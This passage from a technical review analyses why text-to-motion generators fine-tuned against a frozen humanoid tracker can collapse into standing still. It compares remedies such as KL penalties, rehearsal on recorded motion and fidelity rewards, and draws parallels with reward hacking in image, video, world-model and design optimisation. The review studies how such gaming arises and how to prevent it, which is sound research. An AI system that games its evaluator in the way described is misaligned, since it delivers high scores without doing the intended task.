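That last result is a gain on both counts over the original generator, but the generator trained on all the AMASS recordings is a better comparison, because extra training on AMASS helps by itself. That generator reached an R@1 of 0.28. Compared with it, filtering lowered R@1 by 0.04 and raised success by 0.11. On CMU, the same comparison shows that filtering lowered R@1 by 0.06 and raised success by 0.21. On both test sets, filtering therefore made the motions easier to track but somewhat reduced their agreement with the text.

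The loss is much smaller than under the tracking reward because every recording that passes the filter is still paired with a correct description. Filtering can narrow the range of movements the generator learns. If the tracker fails on most jumps, the generator trains on fewer jumps and may get worse at them, but it never trains on the word "jump" paired with a person standing still. Reinforcement learning with the tracking reward alone reinforces that pairing whenever the generator responds to a jump instruction with a standing motion.

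This generator did worse in MuJoCo than the one that stands. Its success on CMU dropped from 0.57 to 0.41, slightly below the original generator's 0.43, so its improvement over the original did not carry over to MuJoCo.

*Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026) applies even less optimization pressure because it involves no training. It draws several motions for each instruction, runs each through the tracker and keeps the one the tracker executed best. This cannot fix failures on instructions that lower the pelvis, but a generator trained on data already retargeted to the robot can handle those instructions.

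### How strong the evidence is

The most important open question is whether the KL penalty was on during the ablation. Yue and colleagues include the penalty in their training objective, and their appendix lists a weight of 1.0. They describe the ablation only as removing the alignment reward, so the penalty was most likely still on. In that case, the generator collapsed despite a penalty meant to keep it close to the original. If the penalty was removed too, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty helps.

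The tracking weight of 10 does not make the penalty, which has a weight of 1.0, any weaker in this version. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their spread, so when tracking is the only reward, its weight cancels. Whenever a group contains both successes and failures, the penalty competes with advantages that have a standard deviation of 1.

This scaling also penalizes each failure more heavily as failures become rarer. When 43% of attempts succeed, each failure has an advantage of −0.87, but when 19 out of 20 succeed, the one remaining failure has an advantage of −4.36. If that failure is the last serious attempt at a jump among 19 people standing still, training pushes against it five times as hard as it would have at the start. If the KL penalty was active, it wasn't strong enough to prevent the collapse.

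Yue and colleagues report one figure for each condition, with no repeated runs, error bars or training curves. One of their results suggests that the variation between runs is not negligible. On CMU, the generator trained only on tracking succeeded less often in IsaacGym (0.91) than the one also trained to stay close to recorded motion (0.95). Training on tracking alone should produce at least as much tracking success as training on both objectives. The gap may come from chance, different amounts of training, or an alignment reward that makes the optimisation easier. Differences of a few points in success are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between conditions.

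The text-motion scorer is also weak. It picks the right match for recorded human motion only 29% of the time on CMU, perhaps because many recordings there have similar descriptions. The original generator, at 0.24, was already near this ceiling. If the test set held a tenth of the CMU data, about 550 motions, each R@1 would have a standard error of roughly 0.02 from sampling alone. The difference between 0.24 and 0.26 could then easily be noise, and the filtered generator's 0.19 would be borderline. The drop from 0.26 to 0.09 would still be more than seven standard errors.

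A low ceiling therefore doesn't undermine the main finding, but it limits what we can rule out from the other scores. A scorer that often confuses recorded motions with one another may not detect when a full jump shrinks to a small hop. The version tied to recorded motion could have lost some of its range in this way without a fall in R@1.

These figures come from the June 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the version for ECCV 2026, a computer-vision conference, Yue and colleagues call the frozen tracker a limitation and describe an added method that also trains the tracker.

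### A much smaller effect in PhysMoDPO

Zhang and colleagues also tried tracking as the only reward, and their generator did not collapse. They used OmniControl, a diffusion model that generates motion from text and target paths for chosen joints, such as a hand or the pelvis. They then added three more rewards one at a time: reaching the joint targets, avoiding foot sliding and matching the text. Control error measures how far the executed motion strays from the joint targets.

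| Rewards | Control error | Multimodal distance | FID | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.1998 | 4.23 | 5.82 | 115.12 |
| Tracking only | 0.1467 | 3.43 | 1.61 | 74.76 |
| + joint targets | 0.1447 | 3.41 | 1.45 | 74.47 |
| + foot sliding | 0.1422 | 3.40 | 1.21 | 68.43 |
| + text | 0.1421 | 3.36 | 1.17 | 72.13 |

Training with only the tracking reward left the FID 38% higher and the control error 3% higher than training with the full set of rewards. But the generator was still far better than the original on every measure. The tracking reward accounts for 90% to 94% of the total improvement on each one, including the distance from the text. Under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, this isn't reward hacking, because the generator ended up better than it started.

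Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that tracking alone tends to favour overly conservative motions and makes training diverge faster. Their table gives only weak support for the first claim. Jerk was higher with tracking alone than with any other combination, though stiller motions should have lower jerk. The increase in jerk when they added the text reward fits their view, since they attribute it to more dynamic movement. The table reports only final scores, so it can't show whether training diverged faster.

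Several features of the experiment would make a collapse less likely:

- The training pairs contain only motions that the generator had already sampled. If standing made up 1% of its output, only 11% of groups of 12 would contain a standing motion that could win. At 5%, the figure would be 46%.
- The comparison used a single round, so the generator never produced a fresh batch of easier motions from which to build new pairs. Yue and colleagues' generator kept sampling from its latest version, which lets a small shift feed on itself.
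- The preference loss measures each change against a fixed reference model, and a further term trains the generator directly on the winning motions.
- The joint targets come from recorded motion. A generator that receives a path for the pelvis across the room is unlikely to produce standing in the first place.

The two teams also score different things, so the same change in a generator could look like progress under one method and drift under the other. Zhang and colleagues apply the text measures to the executed motion, so every fall that training prevents improves those scores. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a jump that would end in a fall can still look like a good jump.

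The type of reward probably doesn't explain the difference. If anything, the squared tracking error that Zhang and colleagues use should favour stillness more than a pass-or-fail reward would.

Zhang and colleagues found that a second and third round kept improving the results when they used all four rewards, and the FID fell from 1.17 to 0.93. They don't report round-by-round results for the tracking reward alone. The tracking-only generator might have got worse in later rounds, as their remark about divergence implies.

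### The same update rule without a collapse

Another experiment makes GRPO a less likely cause. *Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language* (2025) describes Humanoid-LLA, a language model that writes a short plan for the movement and then a series of motion codes, which a controller carries out on a simulated G1. Its GRPO training combines a tracking reward, a reward for correctly formatted answers, and a reward for resembling the recorded motion and its description. One ablation removed only the resemblance reward.

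With tracking as the only reward, success rose from 68.6% after supervised training to 85.3%, and agreement with the text did not fall (R@3 went from 0.331 to 0.342). FID improved from 5.13 to 4.60, and the spread among the generated motions grew slightly, whereas it would shrink if they all turned into standing. Restoring the missing reward raised R@3 to 0.447 and success to 87.6%. Tracking alone produced most of the gain in success but less than a tenth of the gain in agreement with the text.

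*Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language* attributes conservative behaviour to the pass-or-fail reward of Yue and colleagues, and uses graded scores for position and acceleration instead. The graded scores may help, but the ablation can't prove it because the two systems differ in many other ways. The main text does not specify whether the position score compares the robot with the generated motion or the recorded one. If it uses the recorded motion, the supposedly text-free reward contains much information about the text.

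Another possible explanation is the choice of training data. The Humanoid-LLA team ran reinforcement learning only on the motions their tracker could execute, about 70% of the dataset. Yue and colleagues describe no such filter. If an instruction asks for a cartwheel and the tracker fails on every cartwheel, a pass-or-fail reward never rewards a cartwheel, however many samples the generator draws, so the generator can earn the reward only by producing a different motion. If the tracker can execute the movement, a motion that follows the instruction can also earn the reward, and standing has much less of an advantage.

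Ling and colleagues also saw little drift when they rewarded a generator for its results with a frozen tracker. R@1 fell only from 0.774 to 0.767, though they also used a KL penalty and repeated training on the original pairs. Collapse is therefore not the usual outcome in these experiments. The one clear case of collapse combined a pass-or-fail reward, continuous sampling and no filter on the instructions, and no team has yet varied these factors one at a time.

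## Where else does a generator learn to please a fixed evaluator?

Researchers in other fields also train models or search for designs against a fixed evaluator, and some of the results resemble the collapse to standing. A few of these evaluators score outputs correctly but leave out part of the goal, as the tracker does. More often, the evaluator gives high scores to outputs that don't deserve them. The difference matters because many remedies from these fields correct the evaluator.

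### When the evaluator leaves something out

The closest parallel comes from robot arms. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, fine-tuned a video generator that receives a camera image and an instruction and produces a video of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers joint commands from a few consecutive frames, turns the video into commands for the arm. The team trained this network on robot demonstrations, froze it, and rewarded the generator for videos that decode into smooth commands within the robot's limits:

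R = −( w₁·jerk + w₂·acceleration + w₃·excess speed + w₄·excess acceleration )

Each term is a penalty that is zero when the quantity it penalizes is zero, so an arm that never moves gets R = 0, the highest possible score, whatever the instruction.

Training helped at first. Average success on 21 simulated tasks rose from 45.8% to 52.3%. Human raters found the arm's movement plausible in 91.4% of videos, up from 70.5%, while the share of videos that followed the instruction hardly changed (90.5% before, 89.5% after). But with longer training, the team saw high-scoring videos with wrong contacts, distorted arms or almost no movement. To catch these failures, they watched held-out videos, checking that the arm was intact and the task was progressing, and stopped training before the damage became persistent. They show examples of the failures but don't count them.

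Wang and colleagues also decoded the videos with a second network that was not used in the reward. Success rose by 6.2 points, compared with 6.5 with the original decoder, so most of the gain did not depend on peculiarities of the original decoder. However, like a test with a second tracker, this test can't detect stillness.

Image generation offers a case with better measurements. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) optimises the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against a fixed evaluator called GenEval. This program detects the objects in an image and checks their number, colours and positions. DeQA, a separate network, rates image quality.

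| Generator | GenEval score | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 |
| Fine-tuned without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| Fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 |

If the prompt asks for four giraffes, GenEval can correctly detect all four even in a very ugly image. The KL penalty preserved nearly all the image quality without lowering the final score. Yue and colleagues' generator probably collapsed despite such a penalty. One possible reason for the difference is that the original image generator already produced many images that were both correct and attractive, so training could favour those. For a difficult movement, the motion generator may rarely or never produce a version that is both faithful and trackable.

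*Flow-GRPO* reports that the penalty lengthens training and that some prompts still produce reward hacking, and *GARDO* (2025) adds that it hinders exploration. When the reward was a learned preference score, image quality did not drop without the penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical images. Quality scores can therefore stay high even when the generator loses diversity.

DeQA is also poor at detecting malformed images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults. DeQA scored the clean image higher in 104 pairs, which is close to chance. A score of 4.01 is therefore weak evidence that the images are free of such faults.

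### When the evaluator is wrong

In an early example from simulated robotics, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained robots on human judgements. People compared two short clips, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot's policy trained on the predicted reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it. OpenAI shows this in an animation but doesn't report how often it happened.

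New human judgements kept updating the reward model in this case, but the camera view was fixed and made depth hard to judge. More comparisons from the same view would probably have repeated the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth.

Policies can exploit world models in a similar way. A world model is a network that learns to simulate what will happen when a robot acts. It is never perfect, and a policy trained inside it can exploit its errors to earn returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation.

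In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a G1 humanoid grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Their large world model, already trained on recordings from the robot, stayed fixed while the policy trained. In one predicted sequence, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. Like a motion generator, the policy sent its commands to a frozen tracker, in this case SONIC, which Ling and colleagues used for testing. But its reward came from predicted images, so the policy could be rewarded for physically impossible events.

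To repair the world model, Amigo and colleagues ran the policies that exploited it on the real robot and trained the model on recordings of what happened. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of recordings, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts. Policies trained on predictions from a smaller, less accurate model failed all 10 real-world attempts on each of three tasks.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure much as Skalse and colleagues define hackable rewards. If J is a policy's average return, a world model is exploitable when two policies exist with

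J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π) < J_model(π′)

The reward is the same on both sides, and only the dynamics differ. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. The conditions that make rewards unhackable over a finite set do not give the same protection here. However, a relaxed form of exploitation is avoidable if the policy plans only a limited number of steps ahead.

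Design optimisation has the same problem, even without a generator. Engineers train a network, called a surrogate, to predict how well a design will perform, then adjust a new design to raise the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested this on robot bodies described by 60 numbers, with 25,009 earlier designs as training data. They used the surrogate's gradient to raise the predicted performance, then measured the true performance. The best of 128 optimised designs averaged 0.293 over eight trials, while the best design in the training data scored 0.565.

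Optimisation had moved the designs into regions where the surrogate had no data and overestimated their performance. This failure doesn't occur in every problem. For eight-letter DNA sequences, the same procedure reached 0.977, while the best training example scored 0.439. This search may be safer because only 65,536 such sequences exist.

Trabucco and colleagues change how the surrogate learns. During training, they take 50 gradient steps from recorded designs to find inputs x′ that the surrogate may overrate, and minimise

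½·mean( f(x) − y )² + α·[ mean f(x′) − mean f(x) ]

where f is the surrogate's prediction and y the measured performance of a recorded design x. The second term lowers predictions for the suspicious designs and raises them for recorded ones. Of the methods they compared, only this one beat the best recorded design on all four tasks with continuous inputs. Taking the lowest prediction from several ordinary surrogates raised the robot-body score only to 0.479.

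Learned image scorers have similar weaknesses. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion against a frozen predictor of aesthetic ratings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, and the generator shifted from naturalistic pictures to drawings. The team judged the change by eye and left the problem of over-optimisation to later work.

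Rewarding an image generator for matching the prompt made its images more faithful, but nearly all of them also became more artistic or cartoon-like. The evaluator may have recognised simple cartoons more easily, or the original training images may usually have shown animals washing dishes as cartoons. Only the first explanation would indicate a flaw in the evaluator.

The same experiment slightly weakens the earlier argument about cartwheels that the tracker can never follow. The original generator never succeeded on "a dolphin riding a bike", so that prompt alone would have given no useful reward signal. The generator improved on it because learning transferred from other prompts. A motion generator might learn a difficult movement in the same way, if the tracker can execute it.

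Hong and colleagues later trained Janus-Pro on HPS, a frozen predictor of human preference, and checked the results with other scorers. Janus-Pro generates images piece by piece, as a language model generates text. HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while measures of whether the image contained the right objects fell. The images became oversaturated, with malformed objects and duplicated limbs. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 of the 202 test pairs. *HPSv3++* (2026) attributes such errors to the same shift that misleads surrogates, in which the generator's output moves away from the scorer's training images as the generator changes.

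But on a separate benchmark, the fine-tuned generator's realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 with HPS alone, so these results don't show that it was worse overall than the original. When Hong and colleagues added a reward for images without visible faults, the realism score reached 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. As with PhysMoDPO, the assessment depends on whether the generator is compared with the original or with one trained on a better reward.

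### Which remedies carry over to the tracker

| What was optimised | What stayed fixed | What optimisation found | How the loss showed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot video generator (Wang and colleagues) | Inverse dynamics model | Still arms, wrong contacts, distorted arms | Watching held-out videos | Incomplete, sometimes mistaken |
| Image generator (*Flow-GRPO*) | Object checker | Correct objects in poor images | DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 | Incomplete |
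| Simulated gripper (OpenAI) | Camera view | A grasp that was only apparent | Watching the robot | Mistaken |
| Humanoid policy (Amigo and colleagues) | World model | A box that moved by itself | Trials on the real robot | Mistaken |
| Robot body (Trabucco and colleagues) | Surrogate | Designs with inflated predictions | True score of 0.293 against 0.565 | Mistaken |
| Image generator (Hong and colleagues) | Preference scorer | Oversaturated, malformed images | Other scorers and inspection | Mistaken |
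| Motion generator (Yue and colleagues) | Tracker | Standing | R@1 fell from 0.24 to 0.09 on CMU | Incomplete |

The tracker runs each motion in a physics simulator, so a high score usually means that the robot can execute it. Amigo and colleagues describe a simulator as exact by construction, whereas a learned world model may hallucinate. However, a simulator is exact only in following its own equations, and its friction or contacts can still differ from reality. Yue and colleagues' standing motions also held up in a second simulator, so the tracker's score correctly reflected that they could be executed, but it did not measure whether they followed the instruction.

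Remedies that make an evaluator more accurate therefore do little to stop the generator from producing standing motions. Conservative training lowers scores that are too high, but a standing motion's high tracking score is accurate. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), *GARDO* looks for hacking where the scorer is uncertain, but there is little uncertainty about whether a balanced robot can stand. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) perturbs the scorer's inputs and weights so that the generator can't exploit narrow peaks in the reward, but the peak around standing is broad because a slightly altered standing pose is still easy to follow. Collecting real-robot data, as Amigo and colleagues did, would mostly confirm that the robot can stand.

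Remedies that supply the missing part of the goal transfer much better to motion generation. The equivalent of the reward for fault-free images is a reward for motion that matches the text, although a learned text-motion scorer can be wrong. Held-out checks also transfer if they measure progress on the instruction as well as execution. So does choosing among a few samples, because it limits how far optimisation can go. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of four videos from the original generator, success on three tasks rose from 53.0% to 63.3%, close to the 65.0% they got by fine-tuning.

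A KL penalty also carries over, but its direction matters. The usual penalty averages over what the new generator produces. If the original stood still in 5% of its outputs, always standing costs log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, and a large enough reward can outweigh that. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes an alternative, DDRL, which adds

α · Σ p_data(X) · log( p_data(X)/p(X) )

This average runs over real data, so if the data contain jumps and the generator's probability of jumping approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. For motion, the penalty would have to compare the distributions separately for each instruction. Otherwise a generator could produce the right overall share of jumps but for the wrong instructions.

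Correcting the evaluator still helps with motions that exploit a simulator's contact model. It matters more for Serifi and colleagues' method because their reward predictor is a surrogate, so a generator could produce motions that the predictor overrates and the robot can't perform. Conservative training could reduce that risk, and running the optimised motions through the actual tracker would reveal the error.

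## Does tying the generator to recorded human motion prevent the drift?

Every sentence in a text-motion dataset is paired with a recording of a person doing what the sentence describes. A pure tracking reward ignores that recording, but the training objective can also tie the generator to it. Two teams each trained their generator both with and without this tie. In both cases, the generator trained on tracking alone ended up standing or staying in place, while the tied generator still roughly followed the input. Tying the generator to recorded motion therefore seems to prevent outright collapse, though smaller changes still occurred in both experiments.

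### Three ways to use a recording

The loosest tie compares summaries. Yue and colleagues pass the generated motion X and the paired recording Y through the motion encoder E of a text-motion scorer and measure

‖E(Y) − E(X)‖²

The encoder turns a whole clip into one vector, so X can differ from Y in timing and detail and still land close to it. The paper calls this quantity a reward, although it is a distance. GRPO raises rewards, so taken literally the formula would train the generator to move away from the recording. The results rule that out, because the tied generator matches the text better than the original. The sign is presumably reversed in practice, which with the weights in the appendix gives

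r = 10·(tracking success) − 2·‖E(Y) − E(X)‖²

A successful standing motion then scores higher than a failed jump only if its squared distance from the recording exceeds the jump's by less than 5. On CMU, the average distance between motion and text was 3.6 for the tied generator and 7.4 for the one that learned to stand, and the squares of these differ by about 41. If distances between two motions are of a similar size, the penalty for standing is far larger than the reward it can gain.

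A stricter tie compares the bodies frame by frame. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHMR*, a different group from the one behind *EVA*, use

r_fid = exp( −(mean distance between matching joints) / 0.15 m )

An average error of 5 centimetres scores 0.72, and an average error of 15 centimetres scores 0.37. The comparison uses world coordinates without alignment, so a correct movement in the wrong place or at the wrong moment also loses reward.

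The third method, rehearsal, leaves the reward alone and continues the original supervised training beside it, as Ling and colleagues do.

For a diffusion generator, this means adding noise to a recording Y, asking the generator to recover it as Ŷ, and minimising

‖Y − Ŷ‖² − β · (predicted or measured tracking reward)

A generator that works like a language model instead minimises −log p(Y) for the recording's motion codes, given the sentence.

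Like the penalty in DDRL, rehearsal averages over real data instead of the generator's own output. Let q(X) be the share of recordings for a sentence that show motion X, and a the weight of the supervised term. Training maximises

Σ p(X)·r(X) + a · Σ q(X)·log p(X)

The same derivation as for the KL penalty gives

p(X) = a·q(X) / (λ − r(X))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the earlier example, a jump, a hop and standing have tracking rewards of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. If 65% of the recordings show a jump, 35% a hop and none standing, then with weak rehearsal (a = 0.1) jumps remain but make up only 11% of the output, while hops make up 18% and standing 72%. Standing disappears once a passes about 0.35. The usual KL penalty can't remove it if the original generator sometimes stood still. But hops still gain on jumps, making up 55% of the output at a = 0.5, so even stronger rehearsal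 allows some drift toward smaller jumps.

### Closeness to the recording or to the text

In the other variant of Yue and colleagues' reward, the second term measures distance from the text instead of the recording. Nothing else changed, so this is the most direct comparison between tying the generator to the text and tying it to recorded motion.

| Test set and generator | FID | R@1 | Multimodal distance | Success in IsaacGym | Success in MuJoCo |
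|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU, original | 2.35 | 0.24 | 4.17 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| CMU, tied to recording | 3.61 | 0.26 | 3.63 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CMU, tied to text | 8.23 | 0.21 | 3.65 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AMASS, original | 1.79 | 0.22 | 4.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| AMASS, tied to recording | 3.34 | 0.28 | 3.75 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| AMASS, tied to text | 4.47 | 0.26 | 3.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Tying the generator to either the text or the recorded motion prevented the collapse, and the recording gave better R@1 and FID on both test sets. The better FID is partly expected, because the reward for closeness to the recording directly encourages the match in motion features that FID measures. A sentence also leaves the speed, size and style of a movement open, while a recording fixes them, which may explain why the generated motions as a whole drifted further when tied to text.

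Neither tie gave consistently better tracking. Tying the generator to the recording did better by 14 points in MuJoCo on CMU, and tying it to the text did better by 3 points on AMASS.

Neither tie prevented the drift. With the tie to the recording, FID still rose by 54% on CMU and 87% on AMASS, even though R@1 improved. The choice of tracker also seems to matter. When the team took the tracking reward from PHC, a tracker that works only in simulation, FID on AMASS was 1.84, almost the original value, and R@1 was 0.30. On CMU, the same change lowered R@1 to 0.21. Each condition was run only once, so it's hard to conclude more than that other factors besides the tie affect the drift.

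### A second collapse, and a tie that prevented it

FlowHMR recovers a person's 3D movement from ordinary video instead of generating it from a sentence, but the setup is otherwise similar, and a frozen tracker called PHC+ supplies the reward. Wang and colleagues identify the same risk, that the model may produce motions that are easy to track but don't match the input.

They first trained the generator on about 3,000 hours of synthetic video, for which the true motion is known. Then they ran the tracker on the true motions and kept about 571,000 video-motion pairs that it could follow. For each video, the generator produces eight motions. Each receives the fidelity reward above and a tracking reward of the same form,

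r_track = exp( −(mean distance between executed and reference body) / 0.15 m )

where the distance in any one step can't exceed half a metre. The team standardises the two rewards separately within the group and adds them:

A = (r_fid − mean) / sd + (r_track − mean) / sd

It also discards groups in which every motion succeeds or every motion fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how this handles standing. Suppose a video shows a jump, and the eight samples are five jumps that end in a fall, two clean jumps and one clip of a person standing. All the jumps have a fidelity of 0.7, and standing has 0.1. The tracking rewards are 0.2 for the falls, 0.8 for the clean jumps and 0.95 for standing. On tracking alone, standing has the largest advantage, +1.59, ahead of the clean jumps at +1.12. With both rewards, the advantages are +1.50 for the clean jumps, −0.39 for the falls and −1.05 for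 standing, which now ranks below even the failed jumps.

The experiments agree with this. The team measured errors in joint position on RICH, a dataset with known motion, and tracking success on Wild-4K, a set of 4,182 internet clips:

| Training after the first stage | Joint error, RICH (mm) | Tracking success, Wild-4K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.70 | 78.79% |
| Tracking reward only | 255.67 | 99.62% |
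| Fidelity reward only | 57.29 | 73.79% |
| Both rewards | 56.68 | 82.47% |
| Supervised, trackable recordings | 54.80 | 78.38% |
| Supervised, the tracker's executed versions | 70.80 | 80.25% |

With the tracking reward alone, the generator kept the figure in place, and the joint error more than quadrupled. This second clear collapse weakens two of the explanations for the first, because it happened even though Wang and colleagues used a graded tracking reward instead of a pass-or-fail one and trained only on movements that the tracker could follow.

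Adding the fidelity reward brought the error back to within a millimetre of its starting value. It also removed most of the gain in tracking success, but much of that gain came from not moving. On its own, the fidelity reward improved neither the error nor tracking success, so it seems mainly to limit drift.

The last row of the table shows what happened when the generator learned from the tracker's executed motion instead of the recording. This is an option when the tracker can't quite follow a recording, since executed motion is physically possible by construction. The success rate rose, but the joint error also rose, and in one example the generator lost a leg lift that was visible in the video. The motion drifted here without any reward because the tracker had already removed part of the movement from the training targets.

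In the main comparison, the generator scored 82.47%, against 62.82% for GVHMR, the strongest earlier method. It had already reached 78.79% before reward training, so most of the gap has other causes. On RICH, reward training raised successes from about 90 to 95 out of 185. People who compared motions from before and after reward training preferred the later version in 34 pairs and the earlier one in 19, and rated 76 pairs equal. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but it does count against a hidden loss of quality.

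Diversity fell much more sharply. On 300 videos, the typical distance between motions from different random seeds dropped from 57.25 to 22.86 millimetres. Wang and colleagues point out that less variation between samples is not the same as smaller movements within each one. Lower diversity may even be an advantage for video, because the person in the video moved in only one way.

A related design applies the tie after the tracker. *DiPLO* (2026), which trains a generator for robots that walk and handle objects, rewards closeness between the executed motion and the retargeted recording, alongside reaching the goal. One of its terms is

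exp( −5·‖executed position − recorded position‖² )

A robot that stands still is far from a recorded jump, so a single comparison with the recording measures both execution and fidelity. But a low score doesn't show whether the generator or the tracker caused the error.

### Rehearsal in the first system of this kind

In 2024, Serifi and colleagues combined rehearsal with their learned predictor of the tracker's reward. From a short window m of the reference motion, the predictor estimates the reward that the frozen tracker will go on to collect:

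v(m) = average of ( r₀ + 0.9·r₁ + 0.9²·r₂ + … )

The average runs over the states that the robot might be in, because the network sees only the reference. Unlike the simulator, this network has usable gradients, so the team could train the generator directly on

L = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² − 0.001 · Σ v(m)

with the sum over all the windows in Ŷ.

Both terms apply to the same output, the generator's reconstruction of a noisy recording. When the noise is low, that output starts close to the recording, and the gradient of v can only shift it slightly towards a motion that is easier to track. This probably makes a sudden switch to standing less likely than in GRPO, where one lucky standing sample can receive a large advantage.

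R@3 was 0.680 before fine-tuning and 0.684 after 400,000 steps. FID rose slightly, from 0.415 to 0.472, and the variety of motions generated for the same sentence changed little. The predicted tracking score rose from 8.7 to 9.6, but the generator might have learned to exploit flaws in the predictor, so the actual tracker's errors are a more important check. Its body orientation error fell from 4.1 to 2.3 degrees, and its lower-body joint error fell from 16.1 to 11.4 degrees.

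The individual changes were mostly sensible. A kick that had been too high became lower and steadier, and the robot squatted instead of sitting where there was no chair. But these changes also made the movements smaller or different, so whether they count as drift depends on what the instruction requires.

This is the best result for text-driven motion among the three methods, because agreement with the text, variety and tracking all held steady or improved. But Serifi and colleagues didn't test a version without the supervised term, so the small weight on v, or the fact that it acts only through reconstructions, may explain part of the result.

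### What a recording gets wrong

A sentence usually fits many motions, but a dataset may pair it with only one. If the recording for "a person waves" shows the left hand, a good wave with the right hand loses reward. Suppose half the recordings of waving show each hand, and the two kinds of motion are a distance D apart. If the penalty is the squared distance from the recording, copying either kind gives an average penalty of D²/2, while a motion halfway between them gives only D²/4. The halfway motion, if it exists, would therefore score best even though it matches neither recording.

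The exponential reward in FlowHMR behaves better in this respect. If D is 15 centimetres, copying one kind earns 0.68 on average and the compromise earns 0.61, so the generator scores higher by committing to one hand. But this reward is very strict about timing. A person who walks at 1.2 metres a second and starts half a second late is 60 centimetres behind the recording, and the reward for an otherwise perfect walk falls to 0.02. Unlike a video, a sentence rarely specifies which hand moves and when, so FlowHMR's good results with this reward may not carry over to text.

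Rehearsal handles this problem best. It trains the generator to reproduce the full range of recordings, including waves with either hand, and doesn't score a newly generated right-handed wave against a left-handed recording. This is consistent with Serifi and colleagues' results, in which the variety of motions stayed stable.

The robot also can't perform every recording. In *ViT-H* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a tracker for the G1 completed only 91.0% of the retargeted human motions that served as ground truth in one test set. Tying a generator to the other 9% would train it toward motions that this tracker can't complete. *Unveiling the Impact of Data and Model Scaling on High-Level Control* (2025) likewise found that tracking success dropped significantly when a generator learned from raw robot motion rather than motion filtered and corrected with a tracker.

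Filtering removes the conflict, but it also removes the recordings that tie the generator to human motion for the movements that are hardest to track. If no recording of a cartwheel survives the filter, nothing in the fine-tuning data shows what a cartwheel should look like, and the generator may apply habits it learned on easier instructions. A test set filtered the same way would not reveal this. Keeping the hard recordings also causes problems. When Serifi and colleagues asked their robot to swim, the generator could not fully reconcile the prompt with what the robot can do on land.

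Finally, all these ties need recordings paired with the input. There are far more sentences and videos than matching recordings, which is the main reason to look for a substitute.

### Training on the generator's own best samples

He and colleagues generate robot motion from video and use preference training much like that of Zhang and colleagues. Where a recording exists, they also score closeness to it. Where none exists, they use only tracking accuracy and success. Alongside the preference loss, they add supervised training on the winning sample W:

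L = λ₁·(preference loss) + λ₂·‖W − Ŵ‖²

This term looks almost the same as rehearsal, except that it uses W, which comes from the generator, instead of Y, which comes from a person. If the winner for a jump is someone standing still, this term pulls the generator further towards standing, while rehearsal still pulls it towards a jump. The term can steady training and keep the generator close to motions it already produces, but it adds no independent information about the instruction. Zhang and colleagues have a similar term.

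The generator trained by He and colleagues did not collapse. On internet videos without motion recordings, tracking success rose from 74.8% to 80.0%, and people preferred the new motions to the old ones in 58.7% of comparisons. On two test sets with recordings, accuracy barely changed. The video probably did much to prevent collapse, since it left the generator little freedom to produce standing motions. The frozen copy in the preference loss may have helped too.

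In this system, the tracker followed the motions best when there was half as much recorded data as video-only data, and adding more recordings made tracking worse. However, a stronger tie to demanding recordings could lower the tracking score while keeping the motions closer to the videos, so the result doesn't show that the extra recordings harmed fidelity.

A generator's own output can be a more useful anchor if it dates from before the optimisation. *PhysibleMDM* (Stölzle, Müller and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of the researchers behind the 2024 system, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and searches for random noise that leads to a more feasible motion. The team argue that fine-tuning on physics can't guarantee that every sample is feasible. Before the search, they note when the feet touch the ground in unoptimised samples, and they penalise any departure from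 that pattern. If the first draft contains a jump, a version that keeps both feet on the floor incurs a penalty, and no recording is needed. The same penalty discourages adding a jump to a first draft that stands still.

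## How far should the generator be allowed to move from where it started?

Where no recording exists, the original generator can still serve as an anchor. A KL penalty uses it in this way by subtracting b·D from the reward, where D is the KL divergence for a sentence:

D = Σ p(X) · log( p(X)/p₀(X) )

As before, p₀ is the original generator and p is the current one. D is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if nothing has changed. A limit on D needs no recordings and works for any sentence. But it restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones, and a collapse to standing can raise D less than learning a difficult movement does.

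### Three ways to limit the same distance

Designers can instead set a budget K and maximise the reward while keeping D below K, which leads to the same kind of optimum as subtracting a penalty.

The reference model in DPO is a KL penalty in another form. Under the penalty, the optimum is the original distribution tilted towards high reward, so the reward difference between two motions for the same sentence must equal

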